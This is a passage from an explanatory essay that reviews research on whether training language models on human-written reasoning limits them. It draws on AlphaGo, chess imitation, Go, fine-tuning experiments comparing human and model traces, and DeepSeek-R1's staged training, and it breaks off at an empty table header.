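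Search helped AlphaGo find good moves that its training had made unlikely. A move's initial probability affects how soon the program examines it, but the results of examining it gradually count for more. RLVR has no such procedure, so it rarely reinforces a step that the model almost never writes. The risk that human examples crowd out good alternatives may therefore be greater for language models than it was for AlphaGo.

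AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison with AlphaGo Zero because it had the same network design and learning algorithm but was first trained on human games. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, so any ceiling the human games imposed was well above the best human players. AlphaGo Zero then beat Master 89–11. Starting from human games may have done lasting harm, but the match can't show how much of the gap it caused, because Master also used hand-designed inputs and an older way of evaluating positions.

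### Outplaying the players in the training data

Zhang and colleagues trained chess models that are more like language models than AlphaGo is. The models were transformers with 50 million parameters that learned to predict the next character in written records of games from Lichess, an online chess server. They were given no board or list of rules, received no reward for winning and did no search.

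Each model learned only from players rated below a cut-off of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers measured its strength over 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. For the first model, that is nearly 500 points above its cut-off, enough to win more than nine games in ten against a player rated 1000. At temperature 1, neither model surpassed its cut-off, as the theory of averaging out errors predicts.

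The improvement came mostly from avoiding blunders. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to compare the 1000 model's low-temperature moves in 100 games with the moves it would have made at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but the gain was small in most positions and above 5 points in some. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then ruin it with one move, which a vote among many players often rejects.

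The model with the 1500 cut-off didn't outplay its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were too uniform. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices did become less varied as the cut-off rose. But these positions came mainly from the opening and endgame, and the comparison rests on only three models. A small network that plays from text alone might also get stuck near 1500 for reasons unrelated to its data.

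These results show that imitation can exceed the best contributor to the training data, but not that it can produce new strategies. Many of the players excluded from the training data were already stronger than the models. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect offers no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

Abreu and colleagues followed up the chess study in 2025 with their simulated experts. When each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mainly about those, a model trained on enough experts answered almost every question correctly. Combining facts from different experts was harder. A one-billion-parameter model scored 34% on the two-fact questions, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Letting it write out the intermediate fact raised its score to over 60%, so even a very short chain of thought can help a model combine what different people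 know. But they note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", so self-play is a better place to look for evidence of that.

### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

AlphaZero learned chess by self-play, without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its internal representations still came to correspond to many human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for concepts that people lack.

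Researchers compared the sequences of moves AlphaZero selected with ones it had evaluated and rejected, and searched for patterns of network activity that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept. To check whether a concept was useful, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested that version on new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them equally well, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

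One of the surviving concepts involved a bishop. A grandmaster moved it straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black drove it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The detour draws the pawn forward, which exposes Black's king. Four moves later White gives up a queen for a bishop and a knight. Players normally regard this as a bad trade, and White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7, but with the pawn on h6 White stands better.

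Schut and colleagues gave four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, a set of puzzles based on such concepts. They then showed the grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions and tested them on new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
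| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The study had four participants and no untaught group for comparison, so this result is suggestive at best. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

Still, the bishop manoeuvre is a good candidate for a strategy that is better than human play and absent from it. Players have long provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens, but AlphaZero combined these ideas where doing so goes against human principles. If grandmasters can learn such ideas from a dozen or so examples, people could also write them into future training traces. "Non-human" here means that people hadn't tried the strategy, which is a much weaker limit than being unable to understand it.

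### What professionals had been missing

Superhuman Go programs also exposed weaknesses in the record of human play. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong program, KataGo, to score 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

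Before the programs appeared, moves that departed from earlier play scored 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, presumably because players had a better idea of which traditional moves to abandon.

Memorising the program's moves can't explain all of the improvement. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in the middle of games, where nearly every position was new. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to AI, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

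The change was not a complete break, however. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found only a modest, short-lived disruption in openings. The findings are compatible because Beheim's main measures cover just the first two moves, while Shin and colleagues studied the first 60. *Hybrid social learning* also cites a replay of 300 years of human games in which the players' moves matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more and more often over time. Human play was apparently developing in the same direction as the machines' play, but far more slowly.

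Beheim gives an example of how a good option can disappear from human games. In the early 1990s, a particular eighth move was becoming popular and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the century's strongest players, called it poor, and professionals soon stopped playing it. A model trained on later games would learn to avoid the move, and a majority vote among professionals would only confirm that choice. Shared judgements like this make the ceiling argument plausible, although nobody has shown that Go Seigen was wrong about this move.

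### Why language is harder to search

Go's exact rules gave AlphaGo Zero a perfect verifier and also let it simulate the position that each legal move would produce. Because the scoring rules always determined a winner, every game of self-play provided a reward, so AlphaGo Zero did not have R1-Zero's difficulty in getting a first success.

Much of its strength also came from search. With search, its final version had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing whichever move it thought most likely, was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. A language model that writes one answer straight through is more like the network alone, although it can search to some extent within a long reasoning trace.

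DeepSeek tried to add an AlphaGo-style tree search, which Guo and colleagues list among their unsuccessful attempts. They prompted the model to divide its answers into steps and searched for good sequences of steps, guided by a value model that estimates how promising a partial answer is. They then trained both models on the resulting answers and repeated the process.

DeepSeek says its search didn't scale partly because a piece of text has far too many possible continuations. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, including passing, and AlphaGo Zero's games lasted at most 722 moves. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens per problem in one set of mathematics competitions, choosing each from a vocabulary far larger than 362. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each step, but this could trap the model in solutions that were only locally the best.

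The value model was also hard to train, and without a better one the search couldn't keep improving the language model. Guo and colleagues explain that partial answers are difficult to judge because a model may later revise or contradict what it has written, so reasoning that contains an error may be a few sentences from correcting it. They report that tree search can still improve answers when a trained value model is available, but they couldn't reproduce the cycle of search and imitation that made AlphaGo Zero strong.

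Reasoning models also had narrower verifiers than Go and chess programs. Rules, or a model comparing an answer with a known solution, worked well for short, definite answers but much less well for long-form writing, which has no equivalent of counting the territory on a finished Go board.

The starting points differ even more. AlphaGo Zero's network began with random parameters, whereas Guo and colleagues' base model had been pretrained on mathematics and code, which they credit for its ability to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Its training data also included web pages containing many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A language-model version of the KGS experiment would therefore compare two networks already trained on human data, and it could measure only the effect of giving one of them more human examples.

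## Experiments comparing human-written and model-written reasoning

Several teams have run a language-model version of the KGS experiment, training copies of one pretrained model on text by different writers. In an early example, *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a method like STaR to train PaLM 2 over several rounds on its own correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. This model beat one fine-tuned on the human-written solutions that came with the problems.

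The model could supply many solutions per problem, while the dataset had only one written by a person. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on about 5,000 problems, with one solution per problem from each source, and the model-written solutions still gave better results. PaLM 2 predates reasoning models, so its solutions probably contained little backtracking, and a lack of search in the human-written solutions is unlikely to explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that the wording of the model-written solutions was more familiar to the model. But the comparison covered only problems that the model had already solved at least once, where it had the least to learn from people.

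### Fifty problems and four rewrites

To get good reasoning traces from people, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at the chip company NVIDIA, recruited former competition contestants who were now students, professors and engineers for *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. These volunteers solved 50 hard competition problems, such as finding every integer solution of x² + 2y² = z², and wrote out their thinking in great detail. The team told them not to copy the style of reasoning models.

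The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 50 human traces. They fine-tuned another copy on traces that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model also from Alibaba, generated for the same problems. Each model attempted 256 problems from competitions held in 2024 and 2025, 64 times each. The last column below gives the accuracy of the most common answer among the 64.

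| Traces used for fine-tuning | Number | Average length in tokens | pass@1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model (QwQ) | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
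| Version 4, edited by a model that saw QwQ traces | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Non-reasoning model | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Non-reasoning model that saw QwQ traces | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% | 14.5% |

For comparison, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that did not reason at length scored 11.7%. A model less than half that size scored well above this when trained on 50 QwQ traces, and still reached 17.1% when trained on only 20.

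Du and colleagues based each rewrite on a guess about what the human traces lacked. For version 2, they divided every solution into phases with headings such as "Let's try another approach" and inserted "But wait..." wherever the solver hit an obstacle. For version 3, they added a passage on special cases, a technique they use with human students and call "going back to the first grade".

Version 4 rearranged the steps into an order in which someone might have discovered them. The researchers had noticed that people usually write up a solution after finding it, so they tend to state a conclusion and then justify it. For example, a person who already knows the answer may begin by stating that a triangle is equilateral, whereas a model's trace might first establish that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral.

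None of this improved on the first version, which had the highest pass@1 of the four, although the differences between versions are about four problems out of 256 and may be chance. The gap between human-written and QwQ-written reasoning is much larger, at roughly 14 correct answers per run against 49.

Du and colleagues give no score for the base model on its own, so their results don't establish that the human traces damaged it. With 20 QwQ traces in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the base model scored 5.4%, about the same as after fine-tuning on human traces. The human traces may have taught it nothing without making it worse.

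The training settings also favoured QwQ. The researchers tested several combinations on the QwQ traces, then used the best one for everything. With a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters) ten times higher or lower, even the QwQ traces produced scores of only 6.5% and 8.5%, respectively. Human traces, which start from a different loss, might have needed different settings, but the researchers did not search for them.

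Further tests on the QwQ traces rule out some simple explanations for their success. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers deleted the ten most common phrases of the "but wait" type (18.7%) or chose traces that ended in wrong answers (21.2%). Length was not the reason either, since QwQ traces averaging 2,421 tokens, shorter than any of the four human versions, still gave 19.7%. Du and colleagues suspect that the human set did worse because its several authors wrote in different styles, and 50 examples were too few to make up for this. They did not test this explanation with a set written by a single author. The result also comes from only one student model, and Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters responded poorly even to the QwQ traces.

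The last two rows of the table show that human-written solutions weren't the only ones that made poor training data. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that follows instructions but doesn't reason at length, was prompted to include self-doubt, false starts and remarks like "Wait, does this actually work?" Training on thousands of its correct solutions gave about 12%, well short of QwQ. Any explanation based on human habits of thought must also account for this result.

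### Correct human solutions against wrong model solutions

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used far more than fifty examples, with up to 7,500 human solutions, although their student models were smaller. They also had stronger models, chiefly Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, answer the same problems, and sorted the resulting traces by whether the final answer was right.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 17% and 19% after training on human solutions, while the best synthetic sets brought both to 23%. Before any fine-tuning, the two models had also scored 17% and 19% with four worked examples in the prompt. Training on thousands of human solutions therefore gave no improvement over prompting with four examples, much as in the NVIDIA experiment.

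The difference was greater on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where each training set had 594 examples. Llama reached 39% with human solutions, 58% with model solutions that ended in the right answer, and 59% with model solutions that ended in the wrong one.

Training on wrong solutions can help a model because most of their steps may be right. The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces from Gemma-2-27B-IT and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten right-answer traces and judged four to be fundamentally flawed. In one of these, the problem asked how many four-course programmes a student can build from six courses if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. The model counted the programmes with both mathematics courses three times and got 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, which happened to be the correct answer. Filtering by final answer would keep this trace but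 discard a sound argument with a slip in the last line.

There is a limit to this tolerance. When the researchers had a model write deliberately absurd solutions with invented formulas, and mixed them into the correct ones, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell as their share rose:

| Share of absurd solutions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

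The absurd solutions were also about as easy for the student to predict as the correct model solutions. At the start of training, its loss was 0.59 on the absurd solutions, 0.57 on the correct model solutions and 0.86 on the human solutions. A low starting loss therefore isn't enough to make a trace useful for training, and similarity to the model's own text can be at most part of the explanation.

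### The same reasoning in different words

Chandra and colleagues tested the wording explanation more directly by training on paraphrases of the human solutions. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT write the paraphrases, with instructions to keep the solutions correct and add no new details.

| Training traces | Gemma-2-2B on MATH | Gemma-2-9B on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 17% | 30% |
| Human, paraphrased by a model | 20% | 37% |
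| Model, right answers | 23% | 34% |
| Model, wrong answers | 19% | 32% |

The smaller model gained three points, which is 15 problems out of 500 and could be luck. The larger model gained seven points and did better on paraphrased human solutions than on solutions the paraphrasing model devised itself. Paraphrasing also raised three models' scores on a set of short programming tasks by 5, 6 and 18 percentage points. A change of wording should not have helped this much if the human methods had been the problem.

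However, the measured change in wording was small. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, fell only from 4.00 to 3.87. The paraphrases may also have had a more regular layout or filled in occasional missing steps despite the instructions, and either could help a student model.

Rewriting reasoning traces can greatly change the scores of models trained on them, even when no person wrote the originals. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026) started with about 22,600 model-written traces in Polish. Another model produced a summarized version, a version in childlike language and a longer version, without changing the questions or answers. An 11-billion-parameter model scored 62% on a test of Polish reasoning before training. It scored 70% after training on the long version,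 67% after the original, 53% after the summaries and 50% after the childlike version. An 8-billion-parameter model did best after training on the original, at 37%, and did slightly worse after the long version than with no training. The summaries and childlike traces also left out calculations, so style alone doesn't explain the effect. Still, model-written traces can lower scores too if they have the wrong form, and the right form depends on the model being trained.

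A similar problem arises outside mathematics. *Weasel* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, found that fine-tuning a reasoning model on another source's traces could make it worse. The study's remedy was to keep the expert's actions but have the model write its own reasons for them.

In the NVIDIA experiment, the student scored 4.5% when trained on the human traces and between 7.8% and 10.0% when trained on versions edited by a model. The editor was also instructed to add self-questioning, so better wording may not explain the whole gain. Even if it does, most of the gap to the 19.3% achieved with QwQ's traces remains. Traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct should have been about as familiar to the student as QwQ's, since all three models belong to one family, but the student scored only near 12% with them, so something besides wording separated QwQ's traces from the rest.

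### Whether the missing ingredient is search

Search is the most obvious candidate, and Du and colleagues tried to add it. Besides the "But wait..." headings in the human traces, they had a model merge correct and incorrect solutions into text containing three to six mistakes that were then corrected. Training on the merged solutions gave 11.1%, slightly less than training on the unmerged ones.

That counts against the explanation only if a staged mistake is as useful for training as a real one. In a real search, the failure of one approach often suggests the next. Someone who already knows the solution can insert a wrong turn anywhere, and nothing later in the trace has to depend on it. A model could learn from such traces to write "wait" at intervals without learning when to change course. Even version 4 of the human traces reconstructed how the discovery might have gone.

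Researchers can study search without these complications by generating traces with an algorithm. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained a 28.5-million-parameter model to find the path with the lowest total weight through a small network of nodes arranged in layers. Some traces worked efficiently, layer by layer, averaging 33 steps. Others followed one path as far as it went, then returned to revise earlier results whenever they found a better route, averaging 58 steps.

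With the same number of training tokens, the model trained on the longer, backtracking method solved more new problems than the model trained on the efficient method, despite seeing fewer examples. Length did not explain the difference, since writing every step of the efficient method twice made results slightly worse. Traces that explored in random order did worst, even though they included some backtracking. The model could predict the next token most confidently in the successful traces. Each step in a depth-first search usually extends the previous one, whereas the efficient method jumps around the network.

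The experiment shows that, of two complete searches, a model can learn better from the one whose next step is more predictable, even if that search takes longer. Both methods explore the whole network and neither resembles a textbook solution, so the result doesn't favour messy reasoning over polished reasoning, although it is often read that way. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test Wei and Kim's theorem about examples without dead ends.

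*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) describes a type of puzzle that a model largely failed to learn from written-out search. Symbols replace the digits and operators in a set of equations, and the solver has to work out what each symbol stands for and apply this to a new equation. Patel wrote a program that solved 71% of the puzzles by trying possibilities and backtracking, then turned its steps into traces and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on them. The model solved between 1% and 7% of the puzzles across eleven ways of writing the traces.

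The model had learned to write text that resembled a search. Its arithmetic was right on at least 97% of lines, but its decisions to keep or reject a possibility were right only 16% to 57% of the time. In one trace, it looked for a product ending in 4, correctly calculated that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded on the same line that nothing matched. When Patel gave it the code in advance, so that each step followed from the ones before, its accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%.

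Another of Patel's tasks was to find the rule that turns one string of bits into another. Fine-tuning on hand-written traces that stated the rule without showing how to find it led to about 5% accuracy, while fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts raised accuracy from 53% to 68%. Leaving out the search can therefore make a trace harmful, but including it helps only if the student model can carry it out. This is close to Karpathy's point that a person doesn't know which steps will work for a model, and the same would be true of a trace from a computer program. Patel's study has a single author, and most of its tests adjusted only a small part of the model's parameters, but the failure also appeared in three other models.

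Some evidence also suggests that models don't need every detour in a trace. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut out the middle of model-written traces, where repeated checks and backtracking often accumulate. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 1,000 shortened traces averaged 75.2% on three tests, compared with 73.5% when trained on full traces. Two smaller models trained on 100,000 traces also gained one to two points. The gains are too small to show that detours do harm, and the remaining text still contained some search. But if models needed every dead end to learn, removing so many should have lowered the scores.

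### Human methods rewritten by the student

Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing DeepSeek's complaint about human methods. In both, the student model reads a human solution and then writes its own.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, compared ways to fine-tune a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, using 4,428 olympiad-level problems with human reference solutions. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions gave poor results, both before and after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions worked better, but left out every problem it couldn't solve. For those problems, the researchers gave the model part of the human solution as a hint and had it reason from the beginning in its own way. Adding these hinted traces to the model's unaided ones gave the best final accuracy on all three tests.

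In this experiment, human methods supplied ideas that the model could not find by itself, and adding them to the model's own methods raised the final score. If human methods were a handicap, the score should have fallen. But the hinted traces also covered more and harder problems than the unaided ones, which alone may explain part of the gain.

Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, chose 417 competition problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all of 32 attempts. Training the model directly on human solutions made it worse than it was before, which is stronger evidence of harm than either 2025 study provides. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the solutions that a human reader can fill. For example, one solution uses the fact that an angle is acute without proving it. The model's own rewrites of the solutions,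 made with instructions to show every step, were about four times as long.

Rewriting wasn't enough by itself. A model that can see the solution tends to force its derivation towards the known result, and ordinary SFT on such traces also led to poor scores on new problems. Mendes and colleagues therefore changed the loss. At each token they trained the student π_θ to minimise

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{full}})-\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{results}}),$$

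where π_full is the original model with the whole human solution in its prompt, and π_results is the same model with only a list of the solution's intermediate results. The first term moves the student towards the model that has read the full argument. The second, with a weight γ of 0.1, moves it away from the one that has to invent connections between known results.

| Test | pass@1, before and after | pass@128, before and after |
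|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% → 8.8% | 51.7% → 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% → 4.3% | 41.0% → 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% → 6.4% | 33.5% → 37.8% |

The trained model solved more problems at least once in 128 attempts, but a typical attempt was no better than before training. Without the second term of the loss, pass@128 on BeyondAIME was 44%, so most of that gain came from imitating the model that had read the human solution.

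In the study, the model got worse when it was trained on arguments it had invented after seeing only the correct final answer, which suggests that the human method contributed something the answer alone did not. After ordinary distillation from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, using the same number of tokens per example, the model solved about as many problems within 128 attempts as it did after training on the rewritten human solutions. This suggests that the methods in human-written competition solutions are about as useful to a small model as the methods of a much larger model. The comparison is only approximate because the two training procedures used different losses.

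The same researchers also trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team, again after rewriting the proofs. With half as many tokens, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones. Mendes and colleagues credit the directness of expert proofs, which the missing-search explanation treats as a defect. But they tested the models under limits of at most 4,096 tokens, which can cut off a reasoning model before it finishes, so the models may mainly have learned to reach an answer sooner.

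### What a decisive experiment would need

None of these experiments separates the effect of inferior human strategies from the effects of missing steps and unfamiliar wording. Chandra and colleagues' paraphrases come closest to changing the wording alone. To change the strategy alone, researchers would need to collect human and model solutions that use different methods on the same problems, have one model write out both sets with equal detail and equally many dead ends, and train identical student models on each set. Any remaining difference between the students would be due to the methods.

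Ideally, the human data in such an experiment should start from recordings of people thinking aloud while they solve problems. Psychologists have long used this method, and large collections of transcripts now exist. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes 1,346 transcripts from people working on 30 problems that required no special knowledge. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) analyses nearly 5,000 transcripts of people playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, and converts each transcript into a graph of the player's search.

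Both teams made the recordings to study human reasoning, but they could also serve as training data. The Game of 24 recordings are a particularly good fit, because Chandra and colleagues used Countdown, a general version of the game, and had no human traces to include. But the spoken transcripts in the first collection are short, with a median length of 326 words, and more of them end in wrong answers (836) than in correct ones (507). The *Shape of Thought* results suggest that transcripts with wrong answers could still be useful if enough of their steps are sound.

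Even in a well-controlled experiment of this kind, the models that write the reasoning traces would have learned from human text. Their strategies could therefore still be human ones, even if training on their traces works better than training on new human-written traces.

The models trained in these studies were also far weaker than the people who wrote their examples. NVIDIA's volunteers had solved all 50 of their problems, while the model trained on their examples got about one test problem in twenty right. If human examples do limit a model to the level of the people who write them, these models were too far below that level for the experiments to detect the limit.

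## Experiments comparing imitation with reinforcement learning

Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning change the training method and usually several other things, whereas the experiments on human-written and model-written traces mostly kept the method fixed and changed the examples.

| Training method | Who writes the traces | Does the model train on its own attempts? | Do failed attempts change the model? |
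|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written traces | People | No | No |
| Distillation | Another model | No | No |
| SFT on the model's own correct attempts | The model itself | Yes | No |
| RLVR | The model itself | Yes | Yes |

A failed attempt here means one with a wrong final answer, so a trace that hits a dead end and recovers counts as a success. If RLVR beats SFT on human-written traces, the reason could be that human authorship makes the traces worse training data, that SFT doesn't let the model practice solving problems itself, or that the traces include no failed attempts. Only the first explanation would support DeepSeek's claim about human reasoning.

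### DeepSeek-R1 in stages

DeepSeek published scores for five models that share one base model, V3-Base, but differ in their later training. One of them, R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Part of the gain came from allowing longer attempts. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps.

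The solutions in R1's cold-start traces came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek gathered thousands of problems, had R1-Zero attempt each one several times, and kept the readable attempts that reached the correct answer. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a natural, conversational style. A language model then used their versions as a guide for rewriting more, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues call the motivation for these traces "primarily product-driven", because users prefer reasoning that reads like first-person thought. They acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "current human priors".

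DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on these traces to make a model called Dev1, then trained Dev1 with reinforcement learning to make Dev2. It collected about 600,000 correct reasoning traces from Dev2, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the original V3-Base on the combined set to make Dev3. A final round of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1.

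| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest training stage | RL | SFT | RL | SFT | RL |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
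| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

Dev1 is V3-Base after a short round of SFT, not a later version of R1-Zero, so the drop in mathematics scores between the first two columns doesn't mean that training made a model worse. V3-Base started at 15.6% on AIME, and SFT on a few thousand reworded traces raised its accuracy by about 43 points without any reinforcement learning on the new model. Dev1 beat R1-Zero at programming, including on the hardest LiveCodeBench problems, where it solved 23% to R1-Zero's 17%.

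Guo and colleagues blame Dev1's weaker mathematics on the small size of the cold-start dataset. Dev3's results fit that explanation, since it learned by imitation alone from a far larger dataset and matched R1-Zero on AIME. But the amount of data wasn't the only change, because the model that generated Dev3's traces was stronger in most areas outside olympiad mathematics and science than the model behind Dev1's rewritten traces.

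The finished R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME by 1.9 points, which is less than one problem out of 30, and by much more on programming. R1-Zero stayed ahead on CNMO and GPQA, and DeepSeek's significance tests suggest that those leads aren't due to chance. The leads are the paper's best evidence that a human style of reasoning might hurt a model's performance.

Other differences between R1 and R1-Zero could also explain these results. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, attempts were limited to half the length allowed late in R1-Zero's training. R1 was also rewarded for keeping to one language, and in a separate test this reward slightly lowered programming scores. R1 trained for about 80 hours, compared with 198 for R1-Zero on the same number of chips. Giving a model a cold start on R1-Zero's unedited traces, then training it the same way as R1, would isolate the effect of the human style.

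### The missing comparison with human traces

Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that their model surpasses "counterparts trained through conventional supervised learning on human demonstrations". None of the five models in the table is such a counterpart. The closest is DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base, which scored 39.2% on AIME and 43.2% on CNMO. But V3 also went through reinforcement learning after SFT and doesn't reason at length, so its lower scores can't show how training on human-written traces would have affected R1-Zero.

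In the paper's supplement, Guo and colleagues repeat the claim that models trained on a strong teacher's output consistently beat models trained directly on human data, but they give no scores for the models trained on human data. DeepSeek's experiments therefore don't establish the claim, though it may well be true, since a Qwen model learned much less from NVIDIA's 50 human traces than from 50 QwQ traces.

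The supplement also gives the missing-search explanation, that human responses might teach badly because they often leave out "explicit reflection and verification steps".

DeepSeek ran two smaller tests that are easier to interpret. For one, it wanted a base model that had never seen a reasoning model's traces, so it chose Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1. After about 10,000 reinforcement learning updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%.

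This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without leaked traces from an earlier reasoning model (whether the resulting habits are new is a separate question). It is weaker evidence against imitation, because Alibaba and DeepSeek trained their versions separately, with different data and aims. Reinforcement learning also depends heavily on the base model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer.

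In the other test, imitation worked better than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, and fine-tuned another on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, with no reinforcement learning.

| Test | Direct reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
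| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

SFT can therefore teach a model reasoning that it failed to find through its own reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that imitation is a good way to discover strategies, because the traces came from a much larger model that had already discovered them. The distilled model also scored below R1's 79.8% on AIME. We would expect this if the teacher's ability limits the student's, but the distilled model's smaller size could explain it equally well.

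### Changing the rules after training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-matched comparison. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and images, a first round of SFT on each task. One copy of the resulting model continued with SFT and another switched to reinforcement learning, with equal computing power. The researchers then altered the task.

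In a card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, but in the test they count as 11, 12 and 13. For example, a king, a 9, a 3 and a 2 make 24 as 10 + 9 + 3 + 2 under the training rule and as (13 − 9) × 3 × 2 under the test rule. In a navigation task, the model learns to follow a route with compass directions such as "northeast", then has to use relative ones such as "slightly left". Each prompt includes the current rule.

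| What changed after training | Shared starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
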